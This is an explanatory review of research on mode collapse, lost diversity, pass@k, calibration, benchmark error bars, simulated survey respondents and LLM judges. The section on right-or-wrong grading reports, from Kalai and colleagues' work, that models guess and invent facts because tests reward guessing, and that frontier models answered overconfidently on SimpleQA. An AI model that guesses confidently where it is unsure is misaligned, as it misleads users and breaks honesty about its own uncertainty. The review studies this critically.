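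How much reasoning can add depends on the question. In mathematics and logic it can add a lot, because the answer follows from the information in the question. If the question is when a bridge was built, reasoning can only draw on what the model has stored, and if it is about an invented medical syndrome, there is nothing to find. The biology tasks seem to depend mostly on what the model has stored. Written reasoning helped the Qwen3 model before it was trained on labelled examples, but after that training, the version that reasoned did slightly worse than the one that answered immediately.

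### When no single answer is right

The decomposition so far assumes that each question has one right answer. For an opinion or a preference, the target is itself a distribution. Let $p$ be the distribution of people's answers to a prompt and $q$ the model's. The average log loss of the model on those people's answers is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

The floor is now $H(p)$, which measures the real variety among people, and reducing entropy below it is no longer an improvement. Suppose people are asked how they would most like to spend Sunday, and 50% choose rest, 30% sport and 20% family.

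| Source | Rest, sport, family | Entropy | Divergence from people | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.49 | 0 | 1.49 |
| Model A | 40%, 35%, 25% | 1.56 | 0.03 | 1.52 |
| Model B | 90%, 7%, 3% | 0.56 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| Model C | 20%, 30%, 50% | 1.49 | 0.40 | 1.88 |

Model B always ranks the answers in the right order, so it would look excellent if only its top choice were graded. But it predicts people's answers less well than assigning each answer a probability of one third, which has a log loss of 1.58. Model C would look perfect if judged by entropy alone, because its answers vary exactly as much as people's do, but it assigns the probabilities to the wrong answers.

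Comparing two models this way doesn't require an estimate of $H(p)$, because it cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from the other's. One computes each model's average log loss on the answers of a sample of people and takes the difference. For A and B the difference is 0.72 bits, which equals the difference in their divergences.

The right target also depends on what the model knows about the person. If the prompt mentions that the person is training for a marathon, the target is the distribution of answers from people training for marathons, who may choose sport 80% of the time. The model has gained information if it narrows its answers in response to that detail, but not if it gives everyone the same narrow answer.

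Researchers can compute a model's log loss on long texts that people wrote, even though the possible answers are too many to list. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised this loss, which they use as their measure of diversity. Recalibration is harder for such texts. A single temperature applied to whole texts could correct a model's entropy without raising its log loss, but computing it would require a sum over every possible text. Temperature is usually applied one token at a time, which does not guarantee this result, so the recalibration test is practical mainly for questions with a short list of answers.

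Choosing people's answers as the target is a judgement about what the model is for. That target makes sense for a simulated survey, but on a question about a common misconception it would reward a model for repeating the mistake as often as people do. Christiano's objection applies too, because a user who asks for the most likely answer does not want a random person's answer. For creative requests, a reasonable compromise is to keep only the human answers that raters accept as good and rescale their frequencies to add up to 100%. A model is then not penalised for dropping bad answers, but is still penalised for making any good answer too rare.

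## When outputs narrow, how much is the removal of errors?

When post-training narrows a model's outputs, some of the variety it removes is errors. On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can estimate this share by measuring diversity across all of a model's samples and then across only the correct ones. For Olmo 3, most of the narrowing remained among correct answers on most of these tasks. Researchers disagree about whether that is a real loss, and about a related finding that base models can solve more problems than their post-trained versions if given enough attempts.

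### Diversity among correct answers

Suppose a base model answers a maths problem 16 times and gets it right 8 times. If post-training only removed errors, the aligned model's 16 solutions would be about as varied as the base model's 8 correct ones. If they are less varied, some valid solutions have disappeared or become rare.

Karouzos and colleagues made this comparison on the six of their 15 tasks that have checkable answers. Let $D_{\text{all}}$ be the mean embedding distance between all 16 answers to a prompt, and $D_{\text{cor}}$ the distance between the correct ones, for prompts with at least two. The fall in $D_{\text{all}}$ from the base model to the final one then has two parts:

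$$\Delta D_{\text{all}} = \underbrace{\Delta D_{\text{cor}}}_{\text{narrowing among correct answers}} + \underbrace{\Delta (D_{\text{all}} - D_{\text{cor}})}_{\text{removal of errors}}$$

On GSM8K, the distance between all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.094. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, a drop of 0.061. The second drop is 65% as large as the first, so the removal of errors accounts for the other 35%.

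The table shows the results of this calculation for all six tasks, along with the shares given in the paper's text. In IFEval, the model must write texts that meet a formal condition, such as a minimum length. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of drop remaining (calculated) | Share stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
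| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The shares stated in the paper don't match its own averages. The difference is modest for most tasks, but it changes the conclusion for MBPP. The averages imply that removing errors accounts for 38% of the narrowing on MBPP, so the text has probably swapped the two parts. (For the final Think model, the calculated share is 65% on MBPP, 70% to 71% on maths and 95% on IFEval.) With the calculated figure, MBPP is similar to maths, and HumanEval is the only task where removing errors explains most of the narrowing.

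### Weak points of the comparison

The HumanEval figure is based on very little data. Given 16 attempts at each problem, the base model wrote a working program for only 23 problems (14.0%), while Instruct did so for 161. The paper also lists an average accuracy of 18% for the base model on this task, which is impossible if only 14% of the problems had any correct program. The format of the base model's answers may have caused some of its failures. One RL-Zero model, trained only with rewards for code, solved 66.5% of the problems on the first attempt.

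Comparing averages can also hide a loss of variety when the models solve different problems. Suppose a base model solves only an easy problem, with a distance of 0.10 between its correct answers. The aligned model's distance on that problem is 0.05, but it also solves a hard problem, where its distance is 0.15. Both models average 0.10, although variety on the problem they both solve has halved. A better comparison would include only the problems that both models solve at least twice.

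Embeddings are also a problem for code, because the amount of narrowing depends on the measure used. Among correct HumanEval programs, Instruct kept 74% of the base model's variety by the general text embedding, 85% by an embedding made for code, and all of it by a direct comparison of program structure. Karouzos and colleagues describe Think's correct HumanEval programs as uniform in structure, with a score of 0.53 against 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models, but the 0.89 comes from MBPP, and the base model scored 0.59 on HumanEval.

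Memorised solutions could also make outputs less varied. About 30% of HumanEval's text appears in Instruct's fine-tuning data, and 10% to 15% of the text of the algebra and geometry problems appears in Think's fine-tuning data. But the overlap is under 1.5% for GSM8K and MBPP, where most of the drop in diversity remained among correct answers. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

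"Correct" also means different things on different tasks. On IFEval, a rambling text of the right length passes the check, so the 91% probably includes some bad writing that post-training removed. Stories and questions about contested values have no such check. A language model judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons, which suggests that many of the lost stories were poor, but the comparisons don't measure how many good ideas were also lost.

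### Several answers in one

An aligned model's answers can also resemble each other because each one contains more. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that the apparent loss of diversity comes largely from removing unhelpful content and merging good answers into longer replies. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes/no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each.

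On the controversial questions, the average answer grew from 37 words in the base model to 412 in the chat model. Vocabulary overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, so diversity fell by that measure. But the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model more often presented both sides. A model that presents both sides every time has no variety in its stance, but a user who asks only once learns more from it than from a flat yes or no, as with Christiano's constant "probably". The paper calls variety across samples distributional pluralism and variety within one reply Overton pluralism.

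To check whether anything useful had been lost, GPT-4 rated how fully a chat answer covered each base answer and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful. This is fair evidence that the chat model hadn't dropped many good answers. It is weaker evidence about good ideas, because a clumsy answer with one original point would be rated unhelpful, so losing that point wouldn't count as losing something useful.

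A second, weaker measure of coverage divides the number of words two answers share by the number of words that appear in either. A 37-word answer would score at most 0.09 against a 412-word reply, even if the reply contained all of it. Short answers therefore get low coverage automatically, and they are also likely to be less helpful. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small models, on English questions, with GPT-4 as the main rater.

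The opposing view is that valid alternatives disappear, and the Olmo results support it for maths and code. Merging can't explain much of the narrowing there, because a program normally implements only one method. It can't explain the narrowing in stories either. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both views are right in proportions that depend on the task, which seems fair for tasks with an answer key. For contested values, their measurements fit either view. Sixteen long replies would have a small embedding distance whether they all presented the same range of opinions or all left out the same opinion. Telling these cases apart would require listing the worthwhile points in the base model's answers and looking for them in the aligned model's.

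### How pass@k works

When a problem has a right answer, we can also check whether the model still finds it at all. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly. Running just $k$ attempts gives a noisy result, so researchers draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and compute

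$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If two of ten answers are correct, there are 120 ways to pick three, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. This estimate is right on average. Putting the observed 20% into the first formula instead gives 0.49, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

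Training can make a model better at $k = 1$ and worse at large $k$. For example, it might raise a base model's success rate from 40% to 90% on problem A and lower it from 2% to 0.01% on problem B.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 5 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is more than twice as good as the base model for someone who asks once, but the base model is far better for someone who can make a hundred attempts and check them.

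### Base models at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. They compared models before and after such training on maths, programming and questions about images. The starting models were base models for maths but had already had other post-training for the other tasks. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them at some $k$ in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$.

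The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American maths competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. Even with its temperature raised until its entropy matched the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems.

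The size of the effect varied considerably. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with six different algorithms. At $k = 256$, the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on new olympiad-level problems, while the base model scored 69.1%. All six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH500, an easier set. These results are closer to a tie than to the consistent base-model wins that the paper claims in general.

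Training can add information even when the base model leads at large $k$. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 60%, the log loss on that problem falls from 6.6 bits to 0.7, a large gain even if pass@256 hardly changes. But log loss rises sharply when training makes rare successes much rarer. In the example with problems A and B, the base model's average log loss is 3.5 bits and the trained model's is 6.7, although its accuracy has more than doubled. Recalibration might reverse some of this increase. Training can therefore count as refinement by pass@1 but not by log loss.

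### Lucky guesses and cut-off answers

One reply is that base models reach the right answer at large $k$ by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It found the same pattern as Yue and colleagues with plain pass@k, but many of the base model's successes no longer counted under CoT-Pass@K, while the trained model still scored highly.

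If most of the base model's rare successes are guesses, training lost nothing of value by removing them, and the rise in pass@1 is close to pure refinement. The evidence that they are guesses is mixed. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model (plus one unclear case) and 4 of 6 for the trained model. They also found the crossover in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible. Their samples were small, but CoT-Pass@K is also imperfect evidence, because it relies on an 8-billion-parameter language model to check the reasoning, and that model might reject a base model's untidy but valid solution.

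*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) raises two more practical problems. Base models often write longer answers than trained ones, so a tight length limit cuts off more of theirs. This can hide a crossover by lowering the base model's score at large $k$, or create one by making the base model look worse at $k = 1$ than it is. A convincing crossover also needs two significant differences on the same problems, with the trained model ahead at some small $k$ and behind at some larger one. A set of thirty competition problems is small for this, since each problem is worth 3.3 points.

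### Longer training

Another possible reply is that the training runs were too short for new abilities to appear, but when Yue and colleagues continued one of their runs to 450 steps, coverage got worse.

| Training | New olympiad problems, pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
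| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Accuracy rose mostly early in the run, while coverage fell mostly late. However, the run used only 2,000 training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on new ones. The model may have been overfitting to a small set, so the result doesn't show what long training on many varied problems would do. If coverage kept falling in that setting too, later training would be making the model more reliable at giving common correct answers at the expense of rare ones.

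*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller loss. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proposes an explanation in which the same solution strategies serve many prompts. Under this theory, once strategies have become specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must lower success on some prompt. If the hardest prompts are among those affected, the trained model's pass@k falls below the original model's at large k.

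A model can lose coverage on some prompts and still improve on average. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report that both pass@1 and pass@k improved on maths and database queries when training penalised the model for dropping answers it could give at the start. The usual KL penalty did not protect coverage in Yue and colleagues' test. At a strength of 0.001, it left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

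### Can training add new abilities?

Training on a stronger model's solutions can. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning stayed well above its base model at every $k$ they tested. The teacher's solutions contain information that the student lacked, so this is refinement from new evidence. It would also explain why Olmo's Think model beat its base model even at $k = 16$ on geometry, by 59.7% to 50.3%, after fine-tuning on two teachers. (Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out a crossover further on.)

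Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has a harder time because it learns from differences between a model's own attempts. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts have only about an 8% chance of including a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this missing signal as the reason standard training stays within the base model's range. It claims that training can go further with a curriculum, which controls the order of the training problems. It reasonably counts the range as having grown if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same large number of attempts.

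*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new abilities out of simpler ones the model already has. For example, if a problem requires five steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts and has only a 0.3% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time. This would look like a new ability when measured by pass@256, even though tests of the separate steps would show only that old abilities had become more reliable. The log loss on the problem falls from 16.6 bits to 0.8 whichever way the change is described.

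## How do narrowed and overconfident outputs distort test scores?

Most benchmarks grade one answer at a time and average the grades. Mode collapse cannot be detected from this average, and if "I don't know" earns no credit, a model scores best by guessing. Sampling more answers to each question helps less when a model has collapsed, because its answers to the same question are nearly identical.

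### Why an average of single answers misses collapse

Let $s(x,y)$ be the grade for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the model's probability of giving that answer. Over $N$ prompts, the model's expected score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, s(x,y)$$

Each grade enters the sum separately, so $S$ depends on how good the answers are but not on whether they differ. Suppose a hundred people ask for a bedtime story and a grader marks each story out of ten. A model that writes a hundred different stories, all worth 9, scores the same as a model that sends everyone a single story worth 9. If one of the first model's stories were worth 9.2, the model could raise its score by sending everyone that story. The average is highest when every prompt gets only its best-graded answer, so developers who choose between models by this average favour collapse.

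Olmo 3's grades rose between the base model and the final Instruct model, while its answers became less diverse. WildBench uses checklists to grade answers to difficult requests from real users, and rescales the result so that 5 out of 10 counts as zero. Karouzos and colleagues found that the WildBench score rose from −2.0 to 6.1, while the Vendi Score of 16 answers, a measure of their diversity, fell from 3.5 to 1.8. On news summaries, the win rate against a reference summary rose from 27% to 95%, and the Vendi Score fell from 5.2 to 1.5. The grades probably reflect a real improvement, but they don't show the loss of diversity. Comparing two models side by side doesn't reveal it either, because the judge still sees only one answer from each.

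*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) relays a similar case from a paper by Pandey, in which a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. These figures are second-hand and serve only as an illustration. Bajaj more usefully distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that go unnoticed because nobody has set up the right measurement. Collapse is usually the second kind, since anyone who can query the model can send it the same prompt several times and compare the answers.

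### What sixteen samples are worth

Suppose a test draws $k$ answers to each question and marks each one right or wrong. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single mark and $r$ the correlation between the marks of two answers to the same question. The average of the $k$ marks then has the variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left(k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,r\sigma^2\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left(1 + (k-1)\,r\right)$$

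An average of $n$ independent marks has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent marks that would be just as informative:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect and use it when they interview several people from one household, who tend to give similar answers. With 16 samples and a correlation of 0.9, $k_{\text{eff}}$ is 16/14.5, or about 1.1. Even a million samples per question would be equivalent to only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, independent observations.

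The correlation exists because answers to the same question share its difficulty. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all questions, then

$$r = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly has $r = 0$, while a model that always gets the same half right and the other half wrong has the same expected accuracy but $r = 1$. Mode collapse raises $r$ because it pushes the chance of a correct answer on each question towards 0 or 1.

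A correlation of 0.9 is realistic. On algebra problems, the final Think model answered correctly 76.8% of the time and gave at least one right answer in 16 attempts on 78.8% of the problems. It was therefore right about 97% of the time on the problems it solved at all, which implies that $r$ is at least about 0.89. The base model's figures, 50.0% and 75.6%, imply only that its $r$ is at least 0.32.

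### Error bars that are too short

If a model with $r = 0.9$ answers each of 200 test questions 16 times and scores 50%, treating the 3,200 marks as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. The correct value is 3.4 points, almost four times as large. One answer per question would give 3.5 points, so the other 3,000 answers barely reduce the standard error. Asking 3,200 different questions once each would reduce it to 0.9 points.

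Errors of this size can reverse a conclusion. If two such models differ by 3 points, the naive calculation gives a difference of 2.4 standard errors, which most readers would accept as real, but the correct figure is 0.6 (usually more if both models answered the same questions).

The correct standard error can be computed without knowing $r$, by averaging the marks for each question and dividing the standard deviation of those averages by the square root of the number of questions.

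A third error bar comes from rerunning the same test. In this example, the score would vary by only about 0.3 points from run to run, because the model gives nearly the same answers each time. That figure is correct for someone who cares only about these 200 questions, but it doesn't measure how the model would do on 200 others. It also shrinks as the model collapses, which can make a collapsed model's score look precise.

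### When a majority vote helps

Many researchers draw several answers and grade only the most common one. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority of 15 answers is right 79% of the time. If the model gives the right one only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 21%. With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one, so a model that is right 30% of the time can still gain from voting if its mistakes are spread over many different answers. But if a model is right 99% of the time on some questions and 1% on the rest, voting barely changes its score.

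On the school maths problems in GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the Olmo base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points. Karouzos and colleagues explain that 16 nearly identical answers provide no independent signal. Think's gain was also small because it had little room to improve. It started at 93%, and none of the models found the right answer to more than 97% of the problems in 16 attempts, so voting could have added at most about four points.

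A fairer comparison uses two models that were both right on about 49% of the algebra problems. RL-Zero-Math gained 15 points from voting, while Think with its reasoning suppressed gained 7. The researchers attribute the difference to RL-Zero-Math's correct solutions being about twice as varied as Think's. This is doubtful, because voting counts only final answers, so ten different methods that all give 42 count the same as one method repeated ten times. The base model is a counterexample. It was about as accurate as RL-Zero-Math, and its correct solutions were as varied, but it gained only 9 points. The gain should depend on how often the right answer is more common than the most popular wrong one, and variety among correct solutions is at best a rough guide to that.

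On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting lowered every model's accuracy. The base model fell from 10.0% to 8.6% and Think from 8.6% to 6.9%. With 817 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the individual drops are weak evidence, but accuracy fell in all 16 configurations. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the losses to models converging on the misconception and conclude that collapse amplifies the error. Yet the largest drop, from 12.2% to 8.2%, was in RL-Zero-Code, which had kept nearly all of the base model's variety on this task. Voting amplifies whatever answer is most common, whether or not the model has collapsed. A fully collapsed model would lose nothing from voting, because it would already give the misconception every time.

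### Why right-or-wrong marks reward guessing

Overconfidence can raise a model's test score. A test that marks answers right or wrong and gives nothing for "I don't know" favours guessing over abstaining, as right-or-wrong rewards do in training. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this holds whatever the model believes about the right answer. They argue that models keep inventing facts partly because developers tune them to do well on such tests.

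The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer $-L$ and "I don't know" 0. A model whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right expects to earn $p - (1-p)L$ by giving it. This is more than 0 when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, one sets $L/(1+L) = t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 60% chance earns −0.6. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as 2, a misprint that would put the threshold at 67%.)

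The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 30% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. One model guesses on all 40 and ends up, on average, with 72 right and 28 wrong answers. The other answers "I don't know" to all 40 and ends up with 60 right and none wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Worth answering above | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
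|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 72 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 44 | 60 |
| 3 | 75% | −12 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −180 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the penalty for wrong answers, as some human exams do. A model that has to guess the penalty could lose points for being too cautious on one test and too bold on another, even if it perfectly judges how likely it is to be right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in a follow-up published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA to four frontier models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the instructions stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that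 fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. This is direct evidence of overconfidence, obtained without asking the models to state a percentage.

The experiment also included a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so that comparison is less clean. Like other checks based on agreement, the safeguard should work less well for a collapsed model.

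A single penalty tests only one level of confidence. To test them all, it is easier to use an equivalent scheme in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" earns $t$. A model with confidence $q$ should answer whenever $t$ is below $q$. With $a$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^q a\,dt + \int_q^1 t\,dt = aq + \frac{1-q^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + a - (q-a)^2\right)$$

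Apart from the constants, this is the reward $a - (q-a)^2$ that Damani and colleagues used to train calibrated models. So a test that asks each question several times, stating a different penalty each time, approximates a proper score for accuracy and confidence together.

### Which benchmarks give credit for doubt?

Few popular benchmarks give credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten in September 2025, and nine gave none: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MuSR, SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and the hardest part of MATH. WildBench could give partial credit, but under its grading instructions an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details. The article in Nature again found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks use right-or-wrong grading.

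Some tests measure confidence, including ConfidenceBench and Humanity's Last Exam, but the accuracy score on Humanity's Last Exam still rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues also mention a recent "net score" that subtracts one point for each error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%.

Reporting error and abstention rates isn't enough if people quote only the accuracy. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Accuracy was not intended to be SimpleQA's headline figure.

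### Tests that grade the whole distribution

Mode collapse does affect scores when the task is to reproduce a distribution. For example, researchers in social science and marketing ask language models to answer surveys in the role of many different people. The models' answers should vary as much as real people's answers do.

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) tests a simulated American public. Each simulated person is a demographic description, and the researchers sample one answer per question from the model's probabilities. They divide each statistic of the simulated public by its value among real respondents, and use two separate samples of real people for the null baseline.

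| Statistic, relative to people | Simulated public | A second sample of people |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers within a party | about 0.6 (Gemma), below 0.5 (GPT) | 1.00–1.04 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 2.5–7.6 | 1.01–1.20 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated topics | 1.6–4.6 | 0.98–1.08 |

The spread figures come from one of the study's datasets. All three statistics are far outside the baseline, so sampling error cannot explain them. The simulated Democrats and Republicans agree too much with their own party, and their opinions on climate policy predict their opinions on veterans' health care much better than real people's do.

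Such errors can lead pollsters to survey too few people. The number of people needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, which is the square of the spread. A pollster who planned a survey within one party using 0.6 times the true spread would therefore recruit only 36% of the people needed.

Grading the distribution of each question separately can miss errors in how answers to different questions relate. When the researchers adjusted the answers to every question to match the human totals, the correlations between topics remained 1.54 and 2.43 times too high. For example, suppose half of all people say yes to each of two questions, and 30% say yes to both. The correlation is then 0.2. If half of a simulated public says yes to both questions and the other half says no to both, the totals are the same, but the correlation is 1.

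Averages can also be roughly right while the spread is wrong. In a preregistered study, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), ranking 22 questions by average answer gave roughly the same order for simulated respondents as for real people, with a rank correlation of 0.71. But the simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people do. Fine-tuning on an earlier round of the survey taught the model which questions divide people most, although it still underestimated how much they do. Simulated differences between groups were less reliable. The simulated respondents missed most of the gap between city and country residents in how long they kept their windows open. They also showed a gap between Black and White respondents, when the real gap was small and in the opposite direction.

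These results don't establish that post-training causes the missing variety. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) makes this point about its own simulated respondents, even though earlier work had found that RLHF reduces diversity. Base models are not an easy alternative. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) drew 200 answers to each of a set of described situations and found that instruction-tuned models varied less than people, but base models gave a much higher share of invalid answers, and their valid answers were less stable.

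The way researchers ask for an answer may also matter. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) therefore uses two prompts in its benchmark, one that asks the model for a single answer and one that asks for the whole distribution of a group's answers. It takes the human distributions from two complete surveys to keep their sampling noise small.

### What an evaluation report should state

An average grade can't show any of these problems, so a report has to supply some further information:

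- **Samples.** Readers need the number of questions, the number of answers drawn for each and the rule for combining them, because these choices can change the ranking. On the programming problems in HumanEval, Think beats Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) and loses with sixteen (95.7% against 98.2%).
- **Sampling settings.** These include the temperature, top-p and length limit for every model in the comparison.
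- **Error bars.** The report should compute the standard error from the average for each question and give any variation between reruns separately.
- **Diversity.** An effective number or a Vendi Score needs a baseline beside it. This should be people's answers to the same prompts if possible, with a second human sample to show how much two groups of people differ, and otherwise the base model at the same settings. On tasks with an answer key, the report should also give the figure for correct answers alone.
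- **Confidence.** A Brier score or log loss belongs next to the accuracy, together with the score of a constant forecast. For a model that states no percentages, the report can give its scores under several stated penalties and the share of questions it declined.

A report can include all this in a few lines, as in this example with invented numbers: "We drew 16 answers to each of 500 questions at temperature 1 and top-p 1, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Accuracy was 62.0%, with a standard error of 1.7 points across questions. The Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.24 for a constant forecast of 62%. On 100 creative prompts, the average Vendi Score was 2.1 for 16 answers from the model and 4.3 for answers from 16 people."

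## What happens when the grader is itself a language model?

A language model used as a judge, to grade or rank other models' outputs, can have the same faults as those models. It may settle too firmly on one grade and be as confident in its wrong grades as in its right ones. Different judges also tend to make similar mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a grade is correct than it seems. Only human grades can reveal a mistake that all the judges share.

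### From a distribution to a grade

A typical judge receives a prompt, an answer and the instruction to rate the answer from 1 to 5. It writes a short explanation and then a grade. When it reaches the grade, it has a probability for every possible score, but the software usually keeps only the likeliest one. Suppose a judge grades two answers:

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Likeliest score | Expected score |
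|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5% | 60% | 35% | 4 | 4.3 |
| Answer B | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.7 |

Both answers get a 4, although the judge leans towards 5 for A and towards 3 for B. The expected score, $\sum_s s\,p(s)$, keeps this difference. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, recommend it and prove that it can separate answers that share a likeliest score. It loses information too, since a judge that is certain of a 3 and one that is split evenly between 1 and 5 have the same expected score. (The formula in the paper's main text exponentiates the probabilities before rescaling them, which would shrink the gap between A and B from 0.6 to 0.12. The proof uses the plain average.)

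The test compared each judge's scores with its verdicts on pairs of answers shown side by side. A pair counted as a conflict if the answer with the higher score didn't win, or if equal scores didn't lead to a tie. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, conflicts fell from 23.3% of pairs with ordinary five-point grades to 14.9% with expected scores on a 100-point scale. G-Eval, an older method that also uses the score probabilities, reached 15.8%, so most of the gain comes from using the probabilities at all.

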